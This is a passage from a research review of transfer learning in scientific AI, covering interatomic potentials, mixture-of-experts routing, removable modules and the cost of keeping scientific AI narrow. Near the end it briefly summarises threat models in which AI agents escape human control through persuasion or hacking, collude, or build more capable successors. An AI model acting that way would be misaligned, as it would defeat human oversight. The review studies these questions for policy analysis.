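| Shocks (100 to 1,600) | Pretraining helped clearly with few simulations | Helped a little, until the curves met |
| Fracture (4,000 to 64,000) | Helped at every size, but less with more data | Hurt at the sizes tested |

At best, pretraining roughly halved the error. The choice of network mattered more on the shocks, where MORPH trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned Poseidon at every size. This may be partly because the researchers had to shrink the shock images to fit Poseidon, while MORPH used them at full resolution.

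MORPH did worse on fracture after pretraining, perhaps partly because data on flowing fluids doesn't teach a model much about cracking metal. That can't be the whole explanation, since Poseidon was also pretrained on fluids and improved on the same task. MORPH also seems to have used smaller image patches for fracture than in pretraining, so it may have had to relearn how to process its input.

### Where specialists catch up

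Materials simulation shows most clearly how much target data a model trained from scratch needs to catch up with a pretrained one, because researchers can generate as much of that data as their computing budget allows. An *interatomic potential* is a model that predicts the forces on atoms from their positions, and it is trained on the results of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Universal potentials are pretrained on many materials, and a laboratory can then fine-tune one on the material it studies.

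In *Barocaloric phase transformation from data efficient fine-tuning of machine learned interatomic potentials*, Hedin and Klarbring (2026) did this for ammonium sulfate, a salt that could replace the gases in refrigerators. The table shows the error in the forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. The last column is for a model that also kept training on 50,000 structures from its pretraining data.

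| Training structures | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 37 | 35 |
| 100 | 41 | 21 | 22 |
| 2,403 | 10 | – | – |

The transfer gain from plain fine-tuning fell from 71% with 10 training structures to 48% with 100. A more practical test is whether a simulation reproduces the change in crystal structure that makes the salt useful. Fine-tuned models passed with as few as 5 to 10 training structures, while models trained from scratch did reasonably well with 50 but failed with 25.

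Keeping the model general limited how accurate it could become on the target task. The replay model stopped improving after about 200 structures, probably because it still had to fit the old data. Plain fine-tuning kept improving accuracy on the target task but reduced it on configurations unlike the new data.

Specialists caught up sooner in *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026), which covers seven materials and training sets of 10, 200 and 2,000 structures. With 200 structures, models trained from scratch were as accurate as fine-tuned models of the same size, and often slightly better, for two of the three network designs tested both ways. The third design, GRACE, still did considerably worse from scratch, so how much data a specialist needs to catch up depends on the network, even for one material.

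Some comparisons stop training the specialist too early. *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models beat models trained from scratch when both made 50 passes through the data, which favours a network that starts partly trained. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) is more convincing. Its models trained from scratch needed 700 passes or more, compared with 100 or fewer for the fine-tuned ones, and still had twice the error. They were trained on a varied collection of materials, which may take a specialist much longer to learn than one salt.

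The advantage of pretraining can also last as data grows for a single material. *LightPFP* (2025) reports that small pretrained networks beat networks trained from scratch at every data size tested on a nickel–aluminium alloy. The pretrained networks did almost as well with 100 structures as with 1,529, while those trained from scratch were already levelling off.

### Drug tests, small and large

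*Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models* includes a public set of six tests whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 20. For a network without pretraining, the table compares training on each test alone with training on all six together. The score is the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, and the transfer gain uses 1 minus that score as the error.

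| Test | Training molecules | Alone | Joint | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in rat blood plasma | 120 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Binding in human blood plasma | 135 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Solubility | about 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 12% |
| Removal from cells by a pump protein | about 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Breakdown by rat liver | about 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1% |
| Breakdown by human liver | about 3,000 | 0.57 | 0.56 | −2% |

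The two smallest tests gained by far the most. They also measure nearly the same thing in two species, so each was probably the other's best source of extra data.

Pretraining followed the opposite pattern in KERMT, a model pretrained on 11 million unlabelled molecules. Its lead over the network without pretraining was clearest on tests with more than about 10,000 molecules, and the two were close on smaller ones. KERMT has about 51 million weights and the other network about 5 million, so KERMT probably needed more data to avoid overfitting. KPGT, another pretrained model, did best on small data sets. Pretraining therefore does not reliably help large networks most when data is scarce.

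### When scarcity isn't enough

Joint training can hurt a task that has little data. In a public collection of 25 drug tests, the test for breakdown by rat liver had only about 1,000 training molecules, and joint training cut the score of a network without pretraining from 0.34 to 0.25. The researchers note that the tests in this collection have much less in common than those in the drug company Merck's own data. Appleton, Barnes and Strachan (2025) likewise found in *Data Fusion of Deep Learned Molecular Embeddings for Property Prediction* that ordinary joint models tend to do badly when data is sparse and the properties are only weakly correlated.

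A property's name is a poor guide to whether data is related. Devi, Butler and Sai Gautam (2024), in *Optimal pre-train/fine-tune strategies for accurate material property predictions*, predicted the band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) of 1,103 materials that form thin sheets. A network trained from scratch had an R² of 0.635. Pretraining on the band gaps of 50,000 ordinary crystals lowered it to 0.617, although the average error improved slightly. Pretraining on 100,000 formation energies, a different property, raised it to 0.670. Pretraining on seven properties together gave 0.671, almost the same as formation energies alone.

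A task with little data is likely to gain when the other data contains most of what the task needs. *Transfer learning of GW Bethe–Salpeter equation excitation energies* describes an ideal case, in which a fast calculation gives rough values of a quantity that takes much more computation to calculate accurately. Pretraining on the rough values cut the error by up to two-thirds.

Transfer also requires enough data from the target task. Devi and colleagues found that transfer beat training from scratch with 100 to 800 examples, but not with 10. But ten structures were enough for ammonium sulfate because each has 60 atoms with a force in three directions, so the model had 1,800 numbers to learn from instead of 10.

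### Why the largest gains are hard to measure

A task with few training examples usually has few test examples too. If the usual 80–20 split applied, the plasma tests had about 30 test molecules each. With that many, a measured score of 0.50 could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. With 750 molecules, the range is 0.45 to 0.55. A gain of 0.38 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

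Percentage gains can also mislead when the specialist model has learned almost nothing. For the piezoelectric modulus, which describes how a material generates charge under pressure, Devi and colleagues had only 941 examples. Percentage improvements from pretraining were about ten times as large as for other properties because the specialist's score was near zero, and R² stayed below 0.1 even with pretraining.

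A model with a low average error can still get some cases wrong. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a potential on 200 structures of molybdenum disulfide and got a force error of only 0.039 electronvolts per ångström, but it gave the wrong energy for a sulfur atom jumping into a gap in the crystal. With 2,000 structures, the error was 0.030 and the energy was right. Such jumps are rare, so they hardly affect the average error.

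Researchers can avoid a small test set by taking a task with plenty of data and hiding most of it during training. Hedin and Klarbring tested every model on the same 139 structures, whether it had trained on 10 or 500. But a task with most of its data hidden may not behave like one that has always had little data. Laboratories often have few results because the chemistry is new, and the broad data is least likely to include anything similar to new chemistry.

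## Can modular models share learning and still be taken apart?

Modular models can share learning between tasks, but a module can usually be removed cleanly only if its builders trained it separately from the rest. Users of scientific models may want both shared learning and the option of removal. A laboratory with 50 structures of a new salt benefits from a network trained on millions of other structures, while a company that contributed some of those structures may later want its data removed.

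### Four ways to divide a model

Most designs fall between a single shared network and a set of separate ones. One such design uses an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a trained network and then trains while the original weights stay fixed.

| Design | What the tasks share | What deleting one task's part removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk with heads | Every layer except the last few | Only the last few layers |
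| Adapters on a frozen trunk | A trunk that never changes | Everything the model learned from that task's data |
| Mixture of experts | The router, and often some layers and experts | Depends on which tasks trained the same weights |
| Separate specialists, combined at the end | Nothing, or a common starting point | The whole specialist, but not what came from the starting point |

In MELLODDY, for example, a drug company that left could delete its own heads, but training on its compounds would already have changed the trunk that the other nine companies use.

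### How routing works

In a mixture of experts, a router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for each input. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the network has three experts.

1. The router stores a short list of weights for each expert: (1, 0.5) for A, (−1, 1) for B and (0.5, −1) for C. The dot product of each list with the input gives scores of 2, 1 and −1.5.
2. The router keeps the two highest scores, A and B.
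3. It converts these scores to shares that add up to 1, using the softmax formula. A's share is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, and B's is 0.27.
4. Only A and B process the input. If A outputs 10 and B outputs 20, the result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

This input doesn't use expert C, and training on it doesn't change C's weights. If crystals go to C and molecules go to A and B, their gradients can't conflict inside the experts. But learning can't transfer between crystals and molecules there either, so any transfer has to happen in the layers they share.

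### UMA: routing by data set

Interatomic potentials are a good test of these designs because several of them cover the same chemistry. They train on quantum-mechanical calculations, most of which use density functional theory (DFT), which relies on approximations. Chemists use different approximations for molecules and for crystals, so the same arrangement of atoms can have two correct answers.

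*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that Meta trained on 459 million structures from five data sets covering inorganic materials, molecules, catalyst surfaces, molecular crystals, and porous metal-organic frameworks. The models' router receives the elements in the structure, its charge and spin, and a label for the data set whose DFT settings the model should imitate.

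UMA's router gives every expert a share, unlike the router in the example, because switching experts on and off could make the predicted energy jump and spoil a simulation. The experts are *linear*, meaning each one only multiplies its input by weights, so a program can blend them into one before the simulation starts. If two experts have weights of 3 and 5 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the blended weight is 3.4. An input of 2 then gives 6.8, the same as running both experts and mixing their outputs. The router ignores the atoms' positions, so the blend stays the same as the atoms move. With its experts blended, the small model, UMA-S, has 150 million weights but runs like a network with 6 million.

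At this size, a joint network without experts always did worse than networks trained on one data set each, while UMA-S, which routes among experts, roughly matched them. Going from one expert to eight helped a lot, going to 32 helped a little more, and going to 128 added almost nothing. The table compares UMA-S with small specialists. It lists force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, except in the second row.

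| Test | Specialist | UMA-S | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular crystals | 5.39 | 4.77 | 11.5% |
| Energy holding molecular crystals together (kJ/mol) | 6.18 | 2.69 | 56.5% |
| Electrolytes | 15.23 | 13.95 | 8.4% |
| Biomolecules | 6.06 | 5.70 | 5.9% |
| Neutral organic molecules | 20.06 | 20.33 | −1.3% |
| Anions | 10.38 | 10.85 | −4.5% |

Molecular crystals, which had the smallest data set, gained the most, probably with help from the molecule data. The energy that holds a crystal together is the difference between the energy of the crystal and that of its separated molecules, and the specialist crystal model had probably never trained on separated molecules.

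The gains on molecules may come more from capacity than from the other data, because the specialists had no experts. When Wood and colleagues added eight experts to a small network trained only on molecules, its results improved by 25% on biomolecules and 12% on electrolytes. That test covered only the first stage of training, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a specialist with experts might well beat UMA-S on molecules.

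Large networks benefited from joint training even without a mixture of experts. UMA-L, with 700 million weights, had lower errors than specialist models of the same size on most measures, partly because the specialists overfitted.

Published specialists are a harder test. The medium model, UMA-M, had larger force errors than the best of them on unfamiliar inorganic crystals (50.7 against 46.3), catalyst surfaces (15.5 against 11.6) and metal-organic frameworks (10.3 against 7.2). It did much better than the specialist on molecules, but that specialist was a much smaller model. UMA-M's error in predicting how strongly molecules stick to catalysts was about 80% lower than earlier models'. Wood and colleagues suggest that this improvement comes partly from predicting total energies and subtracting them, which a specialist could also do. UMA-M also had the best score on a popular materials leaderboard,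 but only after fine-tuning on data that matched the leaderboard's DFT settings.

Routing by overall composition can also lead to unphysical predictions. In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025) placed a slab of aluminium 100 ångströms from a slab of nickel, too far apart to interact. The energy of the pair should equal the sum of their separate energies, but UMA-M's prediction was off by 1.4 electronvolts. They think the likely cause is that the model uses information about all the elements present, so distant nickel changes how it treats the aluminium.

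### MACE: several heads and old data

Batatia and colleagues wanted one model that works for all chemistry without the user naming a data set. They used a trunk with heads, in a design called MACE:

1. They pretrained the trunk on 100 million inorganic crystals.
2. They attached heads for six further data sets, including molecules, organic reactions and metal surfaces, with 0.3 to 2 million structures each.
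3. They kept 10 million of the original crystals, with their own head, as replay.
4. They trained on a random mixture of all seven sets, leaving every weight free to change, including those in the trunk.

They then tested the crystal head on molecules, which its own training data barely covers. The errors below are in kilocalories per mole, except those for ice, which are in thousandths of an electronvolt.

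| Test | Crystal model before step 2 | Crystal head afterwards | Molecule head | MACE trained on molecules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of ice | 144.6 | 11.2 | 79.6 | – |
| General molecular chemistry | 24.9 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Strained molecules | 10.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Protein fragments | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The crystal head improved on every test, so the shared trunk must have learned about molecules. On general molecular chemistry, the head's accuracy came close to the limit set by its training data, since the DFT method it imitates has an error of 10.6 on the same test.

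The molecule-only model was still the most accurate on molecules, but it had trained on 100 million molecular structures and the molecule head on only 1.2 million, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the other data helped. On crystals, the multi-head model kept most of its accuracy, with slightly higher error on resistance to compression and heat conduction and slightly lower error on shear stiffness.

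Batatia and colleagues reduced the error in predicting how small molecules bind to a varied set of surfaces from the crystal model's 0.140 electronvolts to 0.095, a 32% improvement. They report a 68% improvement, but 68% is the new error as a share of the old one. UMA-M did better than MACE on metal surfaces, with an error of 0.097 against 0.138, but it had trained on about 100 times as many surface structures.

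UMA transferred much less from molecules to crystal settings. With the crystal label, UMA-S had an error of 30.8 on general molecular chemistry, nearly three times that of MACE's crystal head. Batatia and colleagues suggest that UMA's flexibility is the reason, since a network that can process each data set differently may learn less of what the sets have in common. Wood and colleagues' analysis of their own router fits this explanation, as the experts UMA uses for molecules overlap very little with those it uses for other data, apart from a few it also uses for molecular crystals.

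### Separating universal from task-specific weights

*Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) looks at this problem directly. It divides a model's weights into shared ones, which every data set trains, and task-specific ones, which only one data set trains. Setting the task-specific weights to zero leaves a common prediction, and the rest of the model's output is the task's own contribution:

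energy = common part + task-specific part

Many ways of splitting a prediction between a common part and a task-specific part fit the training data about equally well. Suppose a crystal's correct energy is 10. The model can reach it with a common part of 9 and a task-specific part of 1, or with 4 and 6. The second split is likely to fail on a molecule sitting on the crystal's surface, because most of the answer comes from weights trained only on crystals. According to the paper, transfer suffers when the common part is inaccurate and the task-specific part has overfitted to a single domain.

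A penalty on large task-specific weights would favour the first split. It would also leave less in the part a developer could later remove, so training choices that improve transfer tend to make the model harder to take apart.

### Expert routing for equations

The same conflict is stronger in physics models, because different systems can obey different equations. Walrus handles these systems with a single dense network. *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025) instead gives each layer 16 routed experts, four of which are active for any input, and two shared experts that are always active. The choice of experts alone is enough to identify which data set an input came from with 98% accuracy.

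Sharma and Sharma (2026) make a bolder claim in *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing*. Their model, from the company Shodh AI, trained on about 61,000 three-dimensional samples, half from open flow and half from flow through porous material. The router sends each patch of a sample to one expert, and a shared expert also processes every patch. On validation data, the router sent all open-flow patches to one expert and all porous-flow patches to the other, and errors were low for both.

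The preprint doesn't support its title's claim because it has no baseline. Sharma and Sharma didn't train a model on either kind of flow alone or a dense network on the mixture, so we don't know whether there was any interference to remove. The clean split is less surprising than it looks, because a training penalty pushes the router to use its experts evenly. With two experts and two equally common kinds of flow, sending one kind to each expert satisfies that penalty. UMA's comparison is much better evidence that routing reduces interference, since it includes both the dense joint network and the specialists.

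### Portfolios of specialists

Specialist models can also stay separate until prediction time. In *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025) worked with time series, which are measurements taken over time, such as hourly electricity use. They trained small generalist models with 1 to 9 million weights for 200,000 steps, then made specialists by fine-tuning copies for 1,000 more steps on part of the data. To forecast a new series, they hold back its most recent measurements, check which models predict them best, and use the best model or a weighted average.

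These portfolios beat equally sized portfolios of generalists that differed only in their random starting weights. Picking the best specialist, with only 4 million active weights, worked about as well as using a single model with 205 to 500 million weights.

Each specialist spent 99.5% of its training as a generalist, so this result shows that a little specialisation on top of broad training is useful. It isn't evidence against broad training. Specialists for different frequencies, such as hourly or yearly data, had errors about 5% lower than specialists for different subjects, such as energy. A model divided by subject, so that one subject's module can be removed, would therefore be somewhat less accurate.

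A system can also divide inputs between a general model and specialists. *The Complexity Router* (2026) reports a test on 5,089 series in which a router sent 30% to a large pretrained model and the rest to lightweight specialists. The average error was 0.970, compared with 0.989 when the large model handled everything, and the predictions took 70% less computing.

### What it means to remove a module

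A module is usefully separable if removing it also removes its capability. This matters to developers who want to delete a capability or release a model without it, and to auditors who want to learn what a model can do by examining its parts.

Although the MACE experiments weren't meant to test deletion, their results show that deleting a domain's heads doesn't remove everything the model learned from that domain. Deleting all the molecule heads would remove the most accurate predictions for molecules, but the crystal head would still be more than twice as accurate on molecular chemistry as it was before molecule data was added to training.

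Experts aren't necessarily easier to remove. MatRIS-MoE, the model in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), routes by element, so an expert that handles carbon would serve both drug molecules and catalysts. Wood and colleagues show which data sets use which of UMA's experts, but they don't report what happens when an expert is deleted. A developer could withhold most of UMA by releasing only the network blended for one set of elements and one data set, and keeping the experts private. It's unclear how well that network would work on other chemistry.

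FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was built for removal. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how several organisations can each add an expert without sharing their data:

1. The developers train a model on public text.
2. Each organisation copies the public model's expert layers and trains only the copy on its private data. The public expert and all the shared layers stay frozen.
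3. Each organisation also trains its own row of router weights, which scores how well an input suits its expert.
4. The developers put the experts and the rows together, with no further training required.

To remove an organisation's data, the developers delete its expert and its row. No other weights were trained on that data, so the remaining model is the same as if the organisation had never joined. There is a small exception if the developers use an optional step that tunes the router on public text chosen to resemble the private data.

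FlexOlmo did not lose accuracy by training its experts separately. With experts for seven kinds of text, including mathematics, code and academic papers, it scored 41% higher than the public model on average across 31 tests. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together with the same compute.

However, the guarantee covers data, not capability. Deleting the mathematics expert removes the mathematics collection, but the academic papers, textbooks and public web pages also contain mathematics. To find out whether the model has lost a capability, a developer would have to test the reduced model on that subject, then fine-tune it on a few examples and see how quickly the skill returns.

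Withholding a module also fails if people can still use its outputs. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models only on the written reasoning of specialist models in subjects such as chemistry and physics. Without access to the specialists' weights, the student models still closely matched their strengths and weaknesses (a rank correlation of 0.96), even when the two came from different model families.

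Auditors can see which experts a modular model used for a task by recording the router's choices. Testing each expert on its own is a less reliable way to audit the model. On some of FlexOlmo's tests, no single expert trained on private data improved on the public model, but several experts together improved on it significantly. Testing the experts one at a time would have missed those gains.

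## Would positive transfer make it costly to keep scientific AI narrow?

Training each model on one field alone would hurt performance on some tasks with little data. A policy that limits only what the finished model can do would hurt performance much less, because a developer can train a model on many kinds of data and still give it a single job. Most published proposals put more weight on what models can do than on what they learn from, so positive transfer is a weaker objection to them than it first appears.

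### What the proposals would limit

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a collection of task-focused services as an alternative to a general AI agent. Some services would translate text or drive cars, and others would develop new services, so that together they could do whatever a general agent could. People value AI for the tasks it performs, and no single task needs every skill, so Drexler sees little practical reason to build one autonomous system with all of them. Developers can also constrain a service by limiting the information it receives, training it on a focused curriculum, or splitting a complex job among several specialists.

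Drexler would narrow an AI system's task, though, not its knowledge. A translation program works better with knowledge of sport, technical subjects and human motives, but its task is still to translate text. He expected a module that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics texts. This was a guess, and his evidence was that one Google translation model for 12 language pairs came "reasonably close" to the best models for single pairs.

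Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He proposes four kinds of rule:

- Developers would have to measure and report the computation behind large models.
- No model's output could draw on more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second.
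- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Developers of small, weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for an exemption. (A passive system answers questions but can't do much on its own.)
- Developers would need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.

Aguirre wants a great deal of scientific AI within these limits. *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on alternatives in Keep the Future Human, proposes a national programme of AI for science run by three US government agencies. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, a Future of Life Institute press release about a public statement against superintelligence, likewise calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health,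 energy and education. In an opinion piece on the same statement, Williams, a professor of innovation, writes that neither medical breakthroughs nor scientific discovery requires an uncontrollable superintelligence.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the most direct safety case for narrowness, arguing that a system that knows nothing about persuasion or hacking could not escape human control by itself, even if it outperformed every human in its own field. Several narrow agents with complementary skills could still be dangerous if they worked together, as could a single agent that found a way to build a more capable version of itself.

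Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, favour specialists for a different reason: they expect specialists to perform better. They reason that a system with finite energy does better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over endlessly many. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. Neither argument settles the question for science, because scientific fields are a small and highly structured subset of all possible problems, and if two of them share features, the energy a model uses on one also helps with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend that models first acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data, so their specialists might start out quite broad.

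### Why critics expect narrow tools to lose

The best-known objection is that competition will push people from tools to agents. In Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool is a system that only predicts or advises, and an agent is one that also acts. Branwen gives two reasons why agents should outcompete tools.

Requiring a person to approve every step has an economic cost because it slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the other steps get faster. If human approval takes half the time of a trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests where humans teamed up with computers, the human players at first improved on the computer's moves, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

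The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to give advice. The proof has the same weakness as the comparison that Wang and colleagues rejected when they defined negative transfer. An extra option can't make an ideal algorithm worse, but real training can go wrong, and Branwen grants that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

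How much the economic argument matters in science depends on what slows the research down. Suppose a chemist takes one day to review a model's suggestions and the laboratory takes nine days to make and test the molecules. Having an agent do the review would save a tenth of the time. If a one-hour simulation replaced the laboratory work, using the agent would make the whole process about 25 times as fast. Pressure to automate should therefore be much greater in computational fields.

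*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the related claim that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If so, a developer couldn't simply choose to build an AI that is powerful but remains a tool. But the page's examples are general language models, which solve open-ended problems, whereas a network that predicts the next snapshot of a fluid from the current one has little opportunity to learn to act like an agent.

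None of these arguments is about breadth of data. An agent that chooses its own experiments on one family of alloys would have the advantages Branwen describes, but a model that trained on every science and only makes predictions would not.

In *Building an AI Polymath*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Shirley Ho (2026) argues for one model that learns from many sciences. Ho is an astrophysicist who founded Polymathic AI, a research collaboration that builds large scientific models. Her main reason is that natural phenomena cross the boundaries between disciplines, so data on plasma in a laboratory could improve a model of events in space. She describes the idea that such knowledge improves specialised tasks as a hypothesis, and says that researchers still have to work out how to measure the effect.

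### The cost argument

The objection to narrow scientific AI that relies on positive transfer has four steps:

1. Training on many scientific fields improves a model's performance on each task.
2. The improvement is large.
3. A narrow model can't get the same improvement in some other way.
4. Anyone who keeps to narrow models therefore loses scientific results, or loses customers to competitors who don't.

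Broad training does not improve every task. In the matched fluid study, joint training at equal size and compute made predictions worse on every data set. It also worsened predictions for some proteins in the potency tests and for the hardness of metal alloys.

Pretraining on broad data and then fine-tuning usually helps with a task that has little data, provided the broad data contains something relevant. Ho proposes testing this by comparing a model pretrained on field A and fine-tuned on field B with one trained only on B, using the same total compute. She reports that in early fluid dynamics tests, pretraining on simulations of oceans and biological fluids improved predictions for aerodynamics and astrophysics. These fields all involve fluids, so the tests are weak evidence about whether training on chemistry would help with climate.

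### What a gain is worth in data

One way to judge whether a gain is large is to ask how much more data a specialist would need to match it. On many tasks, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data. Suppose that

error = k × n^(−0.3)

where n is the number of training examples and k is a constant. To cut the error by a fraction g, the specialist needs its data multiplied by

(1 − g)^(−1/0.3)

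For a 5% cut, this is 0.95^(−3.33) = 1.19, or 19% more data. For a 20% cut, it is 0.8^(−3.33) = 2.10, or about twice the data. The exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Fall in error | Data needed, exponent 0.2 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.29 times | 1.19 times | 1.11 times |
| 10% | 1.69 times | 1.42 times | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 3.05 times | 2.10 times | 1.56 times |
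| 50% | 32 times | 10 times | 4 times |

At an exponent of 0.3, many of the measured gains are equivalent to modest amounts of extra data. Pooling ten drug companies' data closed about 4% of the gap to perfect predictions, equivalent to roughly 15% more data. Training Med-PaLM M to label chest X-rays as well as describe them gave a transfer gain of 1.3%, equivalent to about 4% more data. A company with a large dataset could probably match these gains by running more experiments.

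The savings depend on the price of a measurement. Mapping gene activity across a slice of tissue costs about $10,000 per sample. For a laboratory with 100 samples, a 5% gain would be worth about 19 more samples, or $190,000, and a 20% gain about 110 more, or $1.1 million. For simulations that take seconds to run, the same gains might be worth almost nothing.

The study of ammonium sulfate, the salt for refrigerators, allows a check against real learning curves. A model trained from scratch had a force error of 41 with 100 structures and 10 with 2,403, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.44. Interpolating between those points suggests that it would need roughly 450 structures to match a pretrained model given 100, and roughly 125 to match one given 10. Pretraining therefore reduced the data needed by a factor of about 4.5 in the first case and 12 in the second. Using an exponent of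 0.3 in the first case would give a factor of nine, twice the 4.5 estimated from the learning curve.

The conversion also assumes that more data always helps, so it fails where joint training raises the best performance a model can reach, as it may for some proteins. Measurement noise can also set a minimum error for both models.

### Can a narrow model get the gain another way?

A narrow model can usually benefit from transfer, as long as somebody is allowed to build a broad model first. A developer can pretrain on many fields, fine-tune on one, and release only the result. The time-series specialists described in the previous section were general models for 99.5% of their training. Aguirre suggests something similar in a footnote, where a developer with a fixed budget of computation uses half of it for general pretraining and the other half for high capability in a narrower range of tasks.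 Training a separate model from scratch for each task would be wasteful when they could all share one starting point.

A developer can also pass on what a generalist has learned without passing on its weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes using a safe generalist that doesn't act on its own to generate synthetic data in one field, then training a narrow model on that data. The narrow model would learn the field without the skills it would need to escape. But if the generalist's mistakes end up in the data, the narrow model will learn those too.

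Separable experts like FlexOlmo's are another route, although so far the evidence for them comes from language, not laboratory data.

These methods also have drawbacks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which is otherwise favourable to specialised systems, notes that several of them can be less efficient to create and store than one general system, much as a phone is handier than a separate torch, camera and microphone. A hospital that uses 40 specialist models has to test, update and secure each one, though each may need much less computation to run than a general model.

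So a policy that limits finished models would still let narrow models get the gain in other ways, but a policy that limits training would rule out some of those ways. If nobody may train on more than one field, there is no broad model to fine-tune and no generalist to produce synthetic data. Developers could still pool data within a field, which may be enough for many tasks.

### Breadth of data and breadth of capability

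A model trained on 50 kinds of physical simulation has broad training data but narrow capabilities. It takes in and returns grids of pressures and velocities. It can't write a persuasive email or break into a computer, because nothing in its training involved either. People who propose limits mainly worry about systems with broad capabilities, especially ones that also plan and act on their own.

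The two kinds of breadth can vary separately, and so can autonomy:

| System | Scientific data | General abilities, such as persuasion | Acts on its own | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid model trained on 50 kinds of simulation | Broad | None | No | Wrong forecasts |
| Model that predicts how viruses spread between cells | Narrow | None | No | Helping to design a dangerous virus |
| General language model that answers questions | Broad, mostly as text | Broad | Little | Misuse across many subjects |
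| Language-model agent that runs a chemistry laboratory | Narrow | Broad | Yes | Unsupervised actions |

Under Aguirre's scheme, the fluid model could probably qualify for the exemption for passive systems, however many kinds of physics it has learned. The virus model could be dangerous even if it is narrow and passive, so he says an expert AI for virology should probably face stricter rules. Positive transfer makes this problem worse, because pretraining on biology in general could help with a dangerous task that has little data, just as it can help with a rare disease.

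His limit on computation would hardly affect models of the first kind. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-4. He set the limit above what any model had used by March 2025, so a scientific model could use more than 100,000 times as much computation as AlphaFold and still comply. The effect is less clear for models like LOGOS, which start from a language model's weights, because the limit covers all the computation that goes into an output and would presumably include the original language model's training.

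Data and capability aren't completely separate. Aguirre warns that greatly increasing any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. A collection of narrow tools can also become a general system once a program coordinates them, and Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Ho's essay covers both kinds of breadth. Much of it is about learning from telescopes, sensors and simulations, which broadens only the data. But she also hopes for autonomous research agents that plan and carry out millions of tasks in parallel, with people stepping in at important points. The transfer experiments support at most the part about data. They don't measure how much a million artificial researchers would speed up science. That speedup is a much larger possible benefit, and the one that strict limits would be most likely to prevent.

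Aguirre acknowledges that cures would take longer without general AI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks that human experts with good tools could achieve most of what people want. He also argues that waiting would do less harm than rushing, since almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later if general AI turns out to be safe. The weak point in this argument is that "almost everyone" leaves out people who die of a curable disease in the meantime. Whether those deaths outweigh the risk of rushing depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, and studies of positive transfer have no bearing on that.

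### General language models as the competition

Narrow scientific tools used to compete with each other, but now they also compete with the general language models that many scientists already use for writing and programming. On average, general models did better than science-specialised ones on the SEE questions about experimental results, and Google's general Gemini 3 Pro easily beat its small medical model on medical licensing questions.

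These results don't show that training on novels and computer code helps with chemistry. But a laboratory chooses the tool that works best, so it may buy a general model instead of a specialized one even if transfer contributed nothing to the general model's lead.

The general model has a financial advantage too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $1 billion on a language model and that scientists account for 2% of its use. If users pay in proportion to their use, scientists cover only $20 million of the cost. The developer of a $50 million chemistry model has to recover the whole amount from chemists. The general model would have this advantage even if broad training didn't improve performance.

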